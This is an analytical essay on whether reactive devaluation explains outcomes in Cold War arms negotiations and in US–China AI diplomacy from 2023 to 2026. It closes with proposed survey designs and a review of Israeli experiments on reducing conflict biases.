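When Moscow did accept, many conservatives were dismayed. The Conservative Caucus ran newspaper advertisements calling the treaty appeasement, and the Republican Senate leader, Robert Dole, said he didn't trust Gorbachev. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher later wrote that she had always disliked the plan and had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept".

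By these accounts, Weinberger and Thatcher had disliked the terms all along and supported the plan as a bluff, expecting Gorbachev to refuse. Their opinion of it didn't fall when he agreed, so the resemblance to Maoz's finding that Israelis liked a concession less once the Palestinians had accepted it is only superficial. Dole's reaction fits reactive devaluation better, although distrust of Gorbachev was also a reason to ask whether he would comply. Whatever bias there was did not stop the treaty, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5. George Shultz, then secretary of state, thought that abandoning a position the administration had defended in public for years would have been politically explosive.

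The Soviet change of mind doesn't require a bias either. Suppose that Moscow valued the absence of American missiles at 10 and its own missiles at 6. In 1981 mass protests in Western Europe might still have blocked the deployment. If Moscow put the chance of deployment at 40%, the zero option was worth

0.4 × 10 − 6 = −2.

Once the American missiles had arrived, the same trade was worth 10 − 6 = 4. A government with these values would reject the plan in 1981 and accept it later, no matter who proposed it.

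However, when the missiles began to arrive in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. The agreement came only under Gorbachev. According to a second article in Boston Review, he wanted to stop the arms race so that he could reform the economy, and the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 strengthened his case. That summer, Soviet military experts urged him to trade away the missiles on both sides because the Pershings could reach their targets so quickly. He also stopped insisting that the British and French arsenals count in the talks. In 1986 Moscow accepted on-site inspections for conventional forces, which set a precedent for the INF Treaty.

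A worse military position and a new leader with different priorities are together enough to explain the acceptance. Soviet leaders may also have valued the offer less in 1981 because it came from Reagan, but the outcome would probably have been the same if they hadn't.

### The nuclear test moratorium

Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as propaganda and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

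Washington's refusal to match a restraint that Moscow was already observing is consistent with reactive devaluation, but it is weak evidence for it. The administration had decided in 1982, three years before Gorbachev's offer, not to resume negotiations on a complete test ban. It wanted to keep testing new warheads. These officials already saw little value in a halt, so the fact that the Soviets proposed one could not have lowered their opinion of it much.

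The Soviet record gave them another reason for caution. In 1961 Moscow had ended an earlier informal moratorium with a large series of tests, which it must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force.

Other Americans were more receptive. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also held back, though it dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October. *Price of Peace* (2020), a study of how people respond to costly reassurance, found a similar division. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals pushed people further apart. Party politics could also explain the House vote, since Democrats held the majority and many had supported a nuclear freeze before Gorbachev took office.

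Meanwhile, scientists worked on verification themselves. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor the two countries' main test sites. By July American seismologists were recording seismic data near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Stations near the Nevada site followed.

Their measurements bore on an existing quarrel. The administration had accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit of 150 kilotons set by a 1974 treaty. To estimate the size of an explosion, seismologists measured the magnitude of its waves and applied a formula based on known tests. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock under Semipalatinsk, so an explosion of the same size registered roughly 0.4 units higher at the Soviet site. A tenfold increase in explosive power adds about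 0.8 units. Applying the Nevada formula without a correction would therefore overstate a Soviet explosion by a factor of

10^(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 3.

American agencies did make an allowance for this, but experts disagreed about its size. Too small an allowance would make a legal Soviet test look like a violation. This mistake resembles naive realism because it treats geological conditions at home as the standard for everyone.

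Joint monitoring helped show that the two countries could share such data, but it didn't bring the Americans into the moratorium. If poor verification had been Washington's main objection, one would expect the monitoring to have softened its position somewhat. This evidence is imperfect, because a few unofficial stations were no substitute for a treaty's inspection system, and when Soviet testing resumed, the authorities had the American instruments switched off during tests. Official experiments in 1988 did help both governments agree on better checks for the 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests, which took effect in 1990. Better verification made that limit possible, but the United States kept testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and stopped only once its own interests had changed.

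### "Strategic stability" in the START talks

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) on long-range nuclear weapons began in 1982 and led to a treaty in 1991. The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted "strategic stability", an idea the American theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had developed in 1961. Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to leave each country able to survive a nuclear attack and strike back, so that neither would gain by striking first.

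*Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 history of the talks, argues that Washington kept the term but changed its meaning to gain an advantage. The Reagan administration treated large land-based missiles with several warheads as the main threat to stability. By American estimates, 75% of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles in 1980, compared with 24% of American ones. A rule against such missiles would therefore mostly affect Soviet forces. The administration called its own new submarine missiles and bombers stabilising because they were hard to destroy, and said less about their growing ability to destroy Soviet missiles in a first strike.

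| Issue | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Treaty of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits, linked to cuts in missiles | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Stricter limits than for other weapons | No special limits | Stricter limits, with a cut from 308 to 154 |
| Cruise missiles launched from aircraft | Allowed | Banned above a range of 600 km | Allowed, under generous counting rules |
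| Cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines | No limits | Banned above a range of 600 km | High limits outside the treaty, without verification |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Banned | Allowed | Allowed, with restrictions |

Moscow kept close to its original position only on mobile missiles. The treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads, but under its counting rules, an American B-52 bomber that could carry 20 cruise missiles counted as carrying 10. A Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could actually deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380.

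One Soviet general remarked that the Americans had discovered a new concept of stability, namely Soviet heavy missiles. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the proposed limits would wreck the structure of Soviet forces and leave that of American forces untouched. American officials privately agreed. "We want to affect their force structure," Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan. Officials also admitted among themselves that mobile missiles could survive an attack better than fixed ones, which should have made them stabilising. Their public objection was that such missiles were hard to verify, but one private objection was that the United States couldn't target them.

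The documents suggest that Soviet negotiators were right to distrust an American plan for "stability", although a psychologist who knew only about their distrust might have suspected reactive devaluation. Crowe understood exactly whom the rules would hurt, but not every American was being cunning. Reagan told his National Security Council in 1982 that fast, accurate missiles were the weapons to worry about, since bombers took 12 hours to arrive and submarine missiles were less precise. He may simply have seen the American arsenal as the harmless one, as naive realism predicts.

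The study measures success by how far each side moved from its opening position, which is a weakness because negotiators often open with demands they expect to drop. The measure also doesn't capture whether a treaty makes both sides safer, which it can do even if it favours one side on most of the disputed points. Some experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry, for example, thought their country relied too heavily on vulnerable missiles and would be safer with the mix of forces the Americans were pushing for.

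Gorbachev signed even though he knew how uneven the concessions were. He complained to Secretary of State James Baker that the American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He thought that small nuclear advantages meant little when either country could destroy the other, and he needed to cut military spending. By 1991 he was also hoping for Western aid. He had earlier expected the Americans to answer large concessions with large ones, because he assumed that their leaders were under similar pressure. This misjudgement of a rival made him too generous, which is the opposite of what reactive devaluation predicts.

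Verification had a more limited effect. In 1988 the Americans said they might allow mobile missiles if both sides could find an adequate way to check them, and the two governments later agreed on rules about where the missiles could be based. The rules made the missiles easier to count but also easier to find and attack, so Moscow gave up some of the protection of mobility in exchange for better verification.

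### Why history can't isolate the author's name

Unlike an experiment, a historical negotiation cannot be repeated under different conditions. Between 1981 and 1987, the Soviet Union got a new leader, American missiles arrived in Europe, and inspectors gained access they had never had before. The proposal also changed, as the final treaty covered shorter-range missiles too. These changes make it impossible to isolate how much Reagan's name hurt the original offer.

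Authorship also isn't random. Governments propose what suits them, so Moscow's plans will usually differ in content from Washington's. The choice of cases is skewed too, because famous treaties are well documented, while an offer that officials rejected after one meeting may leave almost no record. A strong bias would do the most damage in those undocumented cases. Memoirs may be unreliable as well, since Thatcher had a motive to say she had never liked a plan that later proved awkward for her.

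Historical cases can still rule out some explanations by showing the order of events. The 1982 decision, for example, shows that American opposition to a test ban came before Gorbachev's moratorium. Private records can also show whether a suspicion was correct, which the authorship experiments were not designed to do. The most direct evidence of reactive devaluation would be a set of memos in which the same official praised an idea, learned that the rival had adopted it, and then rated it lower without any new information about its terms. None of the three cases includes such memos.

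The archives do record a clear mistake about what a rival believed. At their 1985 Geneva summit, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". One of Reagan's advisers was surprised that Gorbachev would sign this and took it for a major reversal of Soviet policy. According to the second Boston Review article, the Soviet leadership had agreed on the point since the 1970s, and its guidelines for the summit described the statement as the most Moscow could hope to get from Reagan.

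## Whether AI proposals have been judged by their author

Historians can't yet read private memos from the AI talks, but they can compare what each government publicly proposed, how the other replied and what reasons officials gave. If Beijing turned down an idea from Washington but accepted much the same idea from the Dutch, it may have rejected the American version because of who proposed it. Beijing more likely objected to the content if it turned the idea down no matter who proposed it.

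### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should talk about AI, and delegations from the two countries met in Geneva the following May. American officials had told reporters beforehand that US technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese delegation still objected to them.

Both governments described the meeting politely afterwards. The White House added that it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry added that its delegation had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression", and that it wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

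Neither delegation is known to have proposed a draft agreement in Geneva, so there is no known proposal that the other side could have devalued. Singer describes a mismatch in which American technical experts faced Chinese foreign policy experts. Naive realism could still explain this if each government assumed its own idea of the agenda was the obvious one. But Chinese officials may have understood what the Americans wanted to discuss and cared more about chips.

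Singer also writes that China has since begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's. If Chinese interest in these risks was weak in 2024 and has grown, the failure of the first meeting doesn't need a psychological explanation.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

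In March 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a US-led resolution calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. In July, it passed a China-led resolution calling for more help for developing countries in building AI capacity. Both were non-binding and left out military uses.

Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both governments mentioned this in their accounts of the Biden–Xi meeting that November. The resolutions passed without a vote, so either government could have let the other's pass without co-sponsoring it. Their choice to co-sponsor is hard to reconcile with a strong version of reactive devaluation. The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution even though it called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Beijing could quote against the American chip controls.

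However, diplomats from many countries had revised both drafts by then, so neither was still purely the rival's work. A spokesman for the American mission said negotiators had shaped the Chinese resolution to further the approach Washington had set out in March. He was defending a Chinese text by claiming some of it for the United States, as one might if its Chinese origin were a political problem at home. Supporting the resolutions also required little of either government, and opposing them would have annoyed developing countries whose goodwill both wanted.

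### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Proposals on military AI can be compared more closely, because several authors put forward overlapping texts within two years. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on military AI in The Hague. China endorsed the hosts' "call to action". At the same summit, the United States launched its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which China did not endorse.

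| Text | Main author | Clause on nuclear weapons | China's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, February 2023 | The Netherlands and South Korea | None | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, February 2023 | United States | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Not endorsed |
| Revised declaration, November 2023 | United States | None | Not endorsed |
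| Blueprint for action, September 2024 | South Korea and its co-hosts | Much the same as in the first American declaration | Not endorsed |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Both governments | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |

In the first two rows, Beijing accepted a call to action from two American allies and passed over a declaration from Washington at the same event. This looks like reactive devaluation, but the texts also differed in content. The call to action was much vaguer, while the American declaration listed specific practices, such as legal reviews and rigorous testing, and China would have been accepting rules the United States had written. Chinese officials said little in public about their reasons.

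China also declined to endorse the South Korean blueprint, which is evidence that American authorship does not fully explain China's responses. However, South Korea's alliance with the United States may have made the blueprint seem indirectly American. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The difference in wording is a simpler explanation. A rule about every action critical to "informing" a nuclear decision could cover early-warning systems and the analysis of satellite images. The sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision itself. Beijing could therefore consistently reject the broad clause and accept the narrow one, whoever wrote them. This doesn't explain why China also didn't join the revised American declaration, which had dropped the nuclear clause, so something else in that text, or who wrote it,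 must have mattered.

The nuclear statement is still a problem for the theory. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Chinese officials knew that this was Washington's idea, and Xi accepted a version of it within about six months. The American and Chinese governments then published the commitment in nearly the same words. China gave up little by agreeing if, as MacCarthy and Schonander argue, each country already had its own reasons to keep humans in control.

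Authorship seemed to matter even less by February 2026, when neither the United States nor China signed the declaration on military AI at a later summit in the series, held in Spain.

### China's plan for a world AI organisation

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The same day, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan covering access to computing power, open-source development, technical standards and help for poorer countries. A passage on safety called for testing AI systems for risks, sharing information about threats and developing emergency responses.

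The Trump administration did not take up the idea. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

This fits reactive devaluation only loosely, because the US administration also turned down texts that China had not written. In February 2025 it refused to sign the statement that China and others had signed at an AI summit in Paris, chaired by France and India. A year later it voted against appointing the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI. The administration seems to object to international rules and bodies in general, in which case it would have rejected China's proposal for a new body in Shanghai even if another country had made it.

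American policy towards Chinese AI proposals also changed between 2024 and 2025. The Biden administration had co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI. Since the proposals were Chinese in both years, the new administration's view of global governance is a likelier cause of the change than their authorship, though an international organisation also requires much more of states than a resolution does.

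There is one sign that officials in Washington judge a text more harshly if its author is Chinese. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration published three days before Li's speech, told officials to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and said that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. An official who follows this instruction will read a draft more suspiciously if it is Chinese. That suspicion could be a reasonable inference from the plan's claim about what Chinese companies want from standards, but it becomes a bias if the official applies it to subjects where the two countries want the same thing, such as warnings about a model that has escaped its developer's control.

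### The dialogue agreed in May 2026

It is hard to tell who proposed the new dialogue. Chinese experts had been asking for one for months. *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January for official talks to resume, and that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation in February on catastrophic AI risks. American officials also wanted talks, so each government could see the dialogue as partly its own idea.

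The two governments gave it very different prominence. China's foreign ministry announced it, and Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Yet the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) does not mention AI, although it covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the newspaper To Vima describes a similar split over the whole summit, which the White House presented as a trade reset and Beijing as a framework for "strategic stability" lasting several years.

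A fact sheet for American voters naturally starts with sales, so the omission need not reflect devaluation. The dialogue also had no agreed agenda yet. Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider range of subjects. The specialists in a Stanford University forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure how promising the new channels were.

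The political climate was also hostile. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Kratsios had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The work on Israeli students suggests that people who are angry at a rival respond worse to proposals for cooperation. Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue anyway, perhaps because both wanted a successful summit.

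Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to objecting to a proposal because of who would write it. She favoured exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods, but wrote that China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Her objection is to US control over future rules. A country that lets its rival define a "serious incident" may have to accept later changes to the definition, so the objection isn't obviously biased. It would look more like bias if Chinese officials refused an American definition that they were free to amend.

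Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. On 24 July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still promising to work with Washington on what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). The two sides first discussed AI under the new arrangement at a round of trade consultations in September, about eighteen weeks after the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) attributes this account to China's commerce ministry. Neither government publicly blamed the other for the delay.

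### The incident channel

The incident channel is the best test in the record because one government clearly made an offer and the other clearly answered. Bessent described the American proposal as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency reported only that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed issues "relating to AI". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) covers both accounts, but attributes the proposal to both countries in its headline and to Washington alone in its text.

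Less than a week later, both governments announced in separate statements that they had agreed to the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. The American statement is The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

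| | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Who proposed the channel | No mention | No mention |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes, according to the White House | No mention |

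The two governments' sentences on AI match so closely that officials almost certainly negotiated them together and then changed the vocabulary separately. The White House claimed Xi had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". This is a small example of two governments reporting different agreements after approving nearly the same words.

Neither statement credits the United States with the idea, so a Chinese reader who relied on state media might never learn that it was American. This limits what the case can show about the public, because reactive devaluation requires people to know who made a proposal, and only officials and people who followed foreign news knew.

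Those officials did know, and they accepted within days. How much this should count against the theory depends on how likely acceptance was anyway. Suppose that Beijing had a 50% chance of agreeing so quickly if its officials had no bias, and a 30% chance if they had a strong one. Someone who began by thinking both possibilities equally likely should then put the chance of a strong bias at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

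That reduction is real but not large. Both governments wanted something to announce at the summit, which would have made agreement more likely with or without a bias, so the acceptance is weaker evidence about bias.

The idea was also more familiar in Beijing than Bessent's announcement suggests. China's 2025 plan had called for sharing information on threats. In May 2026 Cai proposed mechanisms for incident reporting and early warning, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, proposed mechanisms for communicating about AI-related incidents. A Chinese official could therefore see the American offer as Washington adopting a Chinese idea. If so, Beijing's acceptance of the offer shows little about how it would treat an idea it regarded as purely American.

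The written agreement left the gaps described earlier, such as the missing threshold for an alert, and set no deadline for warnings. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Clauses that impose real burdens could still provoke a reaction that a general promise did not.

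It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place in November. The Korea Times thought the phrase probably referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the governments kept their schedule, since AI did come up there. If they meant a separate session between officials, neither side seems to have publicly reported one by early December.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Press coverage of the Shenzhen summit, such as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), set Xi's call for cooperation beside Trump's rejection of AI rules. The leaders made these statements in different settings, but putting them together makes them look like an offer and a refusal.

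Trump told all the leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting that AI was "almost completely good" but conceded that its bad elements needed careful management. Xi spoke about AI risks in his private meeting with Trump. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on safety and to keep AI under human control. In his message to the APEC meeting, Xi mostly promoted AI, asking for more use of it in industry and easier flows of data across borders.

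Reports also disagree about which rules Trump opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation. If he meant strict rules of any kind, he was restating his domestic policy rather than answering China. IANS adds that he named no particular rule or proposal.

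Trump has also objected that slowing down AI development would help China catch up, as Sedensky reported in September. This argument is about relative advantage and would apply equally to an American senator's proposal for a slowdown. His dislike of regulation also didn't stop him from accepting the incident channel. On 24 September, the day of the White House talks, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs, and the two governments announced the channel within about two days.

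The reported agreement on military AI is harder to assess because its main source is a television interview. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same sentence, AsiaOne reported, he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation.

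Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Xi's general wish for human control over AI is compatible with one, but he had already said much the same in Washington in September, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear commitment. Until there is a shared text, it is safest to say only that an American official reported an agreement and China has not publicly contradicted him.

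Beijing may be silent because Chinese officials object to Bessent's wording, consider the point too obvious to announce, or do not want to commit their armed forces. Reactive devaluation is also possible, but nothing in the public record favours it over these explanations. The US Commerce Department had also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met, which gave Beijing an ordinary reason to stay silent.

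### Whether the content is the obstacle

If the two governments wanted completely different things from AI policy, there would be little need for a bias to explain their disagreements. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared the risks discussed and the forms of governance favoured in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, which they read in the original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of AI systems and the value of consulting many groups.

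The study makes it more plausible that the countries have common ground to negotiate over. It also fits the September agreement, which concerned a risk that both countries had already written about. But overlap in subjects is much weaker than agreement on terms. A Chinese regulator and an American company can both ask for "transparent" algorithms even if the regulator wants them open to the state and the company wants users to understand a decision. Sorting documents by topic hides such differences in construal.

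The documents also mostly describe what each country wants at home. Two governments could have identical testing rules and still refuse to share the results. The study came out before *America's AI Action Plan*, so it can't fully reflect the Trump administration's change of direction. Judging by the study, content is probably not the main obstacle to a general statement or a modest exchange, but it may still be the obstacle to anything more demanding. The study can't show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from bias and how much from competing interests.

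### Sorting the cases

| Proposal | Author | Reply | Reading that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, 2024 | United States | China co-sponsored it | Against reactive devaluation |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity, 2024 | China | The United States co-sponsored it | Against |
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | United States, then joint | China agreed | Against |
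| Incident channel, 2026 | United States | China agreed in under a week | Against, but the idea also had Chinese advocates |
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | China did not endorse it | Fits, but interests explain it about as well |
| World AI organisation, 2025 | China | The United States did not take it up | Interests, with some open suspicion of the author |
| Coordination on AI safety, November 2026 | China | No direct public reply | Unclear |
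| Humans in military decisions, 2026 | Unclear | The United States reported agreement and China has not confirmed it | Unclear |

Geneva and the May dialogue are missing from the table because neither involved a clear offer from one side to the other.

Reactive devaluation isn't needed to explain any of the cases. The American declaration on military AI comes closest, but China would have had to commit to more under that text than under the one it accepted. Four proposals succeeded even though officials knew that the rival had written or promoted them, so the bias can't be strong enough to block every agreement.

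But the accepted proposals also demanded little. Two were non-binding resolutions, one restated existing policy, and one created a channel whose details remain open. As in the incident scheme described earlier, a moderate bias changes a decision only when a draft is barely worth accepting. Hardly any proposals on record ask for a real sacrifice, so a moderate bias would mostly not be visible in these cases.

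Officials may also have held back the harder ideas because they expected a refusal. If an American negotiator drops a plan for joint model testing because she assumes Beijing will distrust it, the plan never enters the public record, and the negotiations would look more harmonious than they are. The plan would also be missing from the record if she dropped it because her own government opposed it, so a shortage of ambitious proposals is not evidence of bias either.

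### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have credited the same AI proposal to different countries. The closest studies asked Chinese citizens about technology cooperation after American protectionism, or asked Americans to imagine a foreign leader's view of a treaty on another subject. The September announcements are an unusually good basis for a direct test.

Researchers could run the replication outlined earlier, which credits one incident plan to Washington, Beijing or a neutral panel. Its target of about 390 people per version comes from the following formula, in which 1.96 stands for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 40%:

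(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

A slightly more cautious formula gives 388.

That sample would be too small for some of the most interesting questions. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 people per version. To show that the effect exists in one country and not the other, researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own sampling error. If support fell by 10 points in China and not at all in the United States, they would need roughly 780 people per version, or about 4,700 in total. A smaller study that found a significant effect in only one country could easily mislead readers into thinking the two publics differed.

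Whether the panel seems neutral depends on the audience. A UN panel might seem neutral to Chinese respondents, whose government wants the UN to lead on AI, but many Americans may share their own government's suspicion of the UN. Researchers could first ask a separate group in each country to rate the fairness of several possible panels, then use one that both groups rated about equally.

A survey could also avoid deceiving anyone, because both governments announced the channel in almost the same words and the shared sentences could truthfully be attributed to either one. It would have to replace "SI" and "AI" with a single term, because otherwise a difference in ratings might come from the vocabulary. Respondents would be reacting to who announced the plan, not strictly to who invented it. A fictional plan would test authorship more cleanly but would mislead some participants until the end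 of the survey.

Researchers could help separate bias from reasonable suspicion by telling some participants that inspectors will check every report. If labeling a proposal as Chinese lowered American support by 10 points without inspections and by 2 with them, most of the drop would probably come from doubts about compliance. If the drop stayed near 10 points even among people who trusted the inspectors and understood the terms the same way, reactive devaluation would be a much better explanation, though some participants might dislike any deal that helps China.

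Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a plan they believe their government wrote, even in an anonymous survey. This could inflate their stated support for Beijing's version, and therefore the gap in support between it and Washington's. The comparison between Washington's version and the neutral panel's would be less affected, so researchers should choose it as the main result for China before collecting data.

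## What has weakened these biases in experiments

Researchers have tried several ways to weaken the two biases, mostly with Israelis and Chinese citizens. Some try to change how people judge a rival or its proposals, while others only reduce the political damage a leader suffers for accepting an offer.

*V* is an official's rating of a draft, as before, and *C* is the harm that accepting it would do her at home. She accepts if *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose that a Chinese draft deserves a 4, reactive devaluation lowers her rating to 2, and *C* is 3, so she refuses. If a remedy removes the bias, she rates the draft at 4 and accepts it. If her president instead finds a good way to explain the agreement to voters, *C* might fall to 1, and she would accept the draft even though she still underrates it.

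Lowering *C* also carries a risk. If a leader badly wants something to announce, *C* can fall to −2, and officials may accept a draft they rate at −1.

### Telling people about naive realism

Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, tested whether people correct for naive realism once they know about it. In three experiments in Israel, two with Jewish citizens and one with Palestinian citizens, some participants read a description of naive realism and others read a neutral text. The researchers then measured how open each participant was to the other side's account of the conflict.

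Hawks who had read about the bias were more open than hawks who had not, among both Jewish and Palestinian participants. Doves showed no such difference. Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin explain in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that the text mentioned neither the rival nor the conflict, so readers had to recognise the bias in themselves. In the third experiment hawks did this more readily than doves, which may be why only hawks changed. Doves were also already less resistant to the other side's account, so they had less room to become more open.

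A single text affected the people who were hardest to persuade, which is encouraging. But participants were judging the other side's account of history rather than an offer, and a hawk might concede that the account deserves a hearing and still devalue the other side's next proposal. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for open-minded answers. A reader who learns about naive realism could use it to explain her opponent's stubbornness but not her own, although the hawks in the third experiment mostly seem to have avoided this.

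Halperin and colleagues mention no follow-up, which is normal in related research. *Neural alignment during outgroup intervention predicts future change of affect towards outgroup* cites a review of a decade of experiments on reducing prejudice, in which only 8% of studies tested for effects a day or more later.

### Exaggerating what hawks already believe

A team led by the psychologist Boaz Hameiri presented hawks with versions of their own beliefs so exaggerated that the conclusion became absurd, instead of contradicting them. Psychologists call this paradoxical thinking, and they first used it in the 1980s to change people's views about gender roles, according to Quartz's *Inside the lab using mind-changing psychology experiments to solve the Israel-Palestine conflict*.

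The first Israeli test began a few months before the 2013 election. Business Insider's *Scientists say there's a surprising way to change people's political views* reports that 161 Jewish Israelis took part, about 60% of them on the political right. Those in the paradoxical group repeatedly came to a laboratory to watch short videos. Hameiri, Porat and colleagues report in *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace* that these participants became more conciliatory. Quartz adds that they were more likely than the comparison group to vote for dovish parties, and that effects were still evident a year later.

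A year is an unusually long time for such an effect to last. However, if the researchers split the 161 people about equally, they could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.44 standard deviations or more, so a significant result may well overstate the true effect. They also had to rely on participants' own reports of their votes, because ballots are secret.

In autumn 2015, when Palestinians were carrying out knife attacks on Israelis, the team tried the idea in a small, largely right-wing and religious city in central Israel. For six weeks, residents saw the campaign on billboards, in brochures and online. In *Can Paradoxical Thinking Promote Peace?*, Jacobs describes 20-second videos that looked like election advertisements. Their message was that Jewish Israelis could not let the conflict end because they needed it to keep seeing themselves as moral.

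The researchers questioned 215 residents before and after the campaign, along with 320 similar people elsewhere. Participants didn't know the questionnaires were connected to the campaign, so they were less likely to be trying to please the researchers. *Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* (2016) reports that hawks in the city became less attached to beliefs that support the conflict. They also expressed less support for aggressive policies and more for conciliatory ones than hawks elsewhere did.

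The main weakness is that only one city received the campaign. If the researchers had assigned 535 people to the two groups one by one, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.09 standard deviations. But anything else that happened in that city during those six weeks would also affect the comparison. Suppose that opinion in a city typically drifts by 0.2 standard deviations relative to its neighbours over such a period. The standard error is then

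√(0.09² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22,

and the campaign would need an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations for the researchers to detect it reliably. They would have needed several cities, some with the campaign and some without, to rule this problem out.

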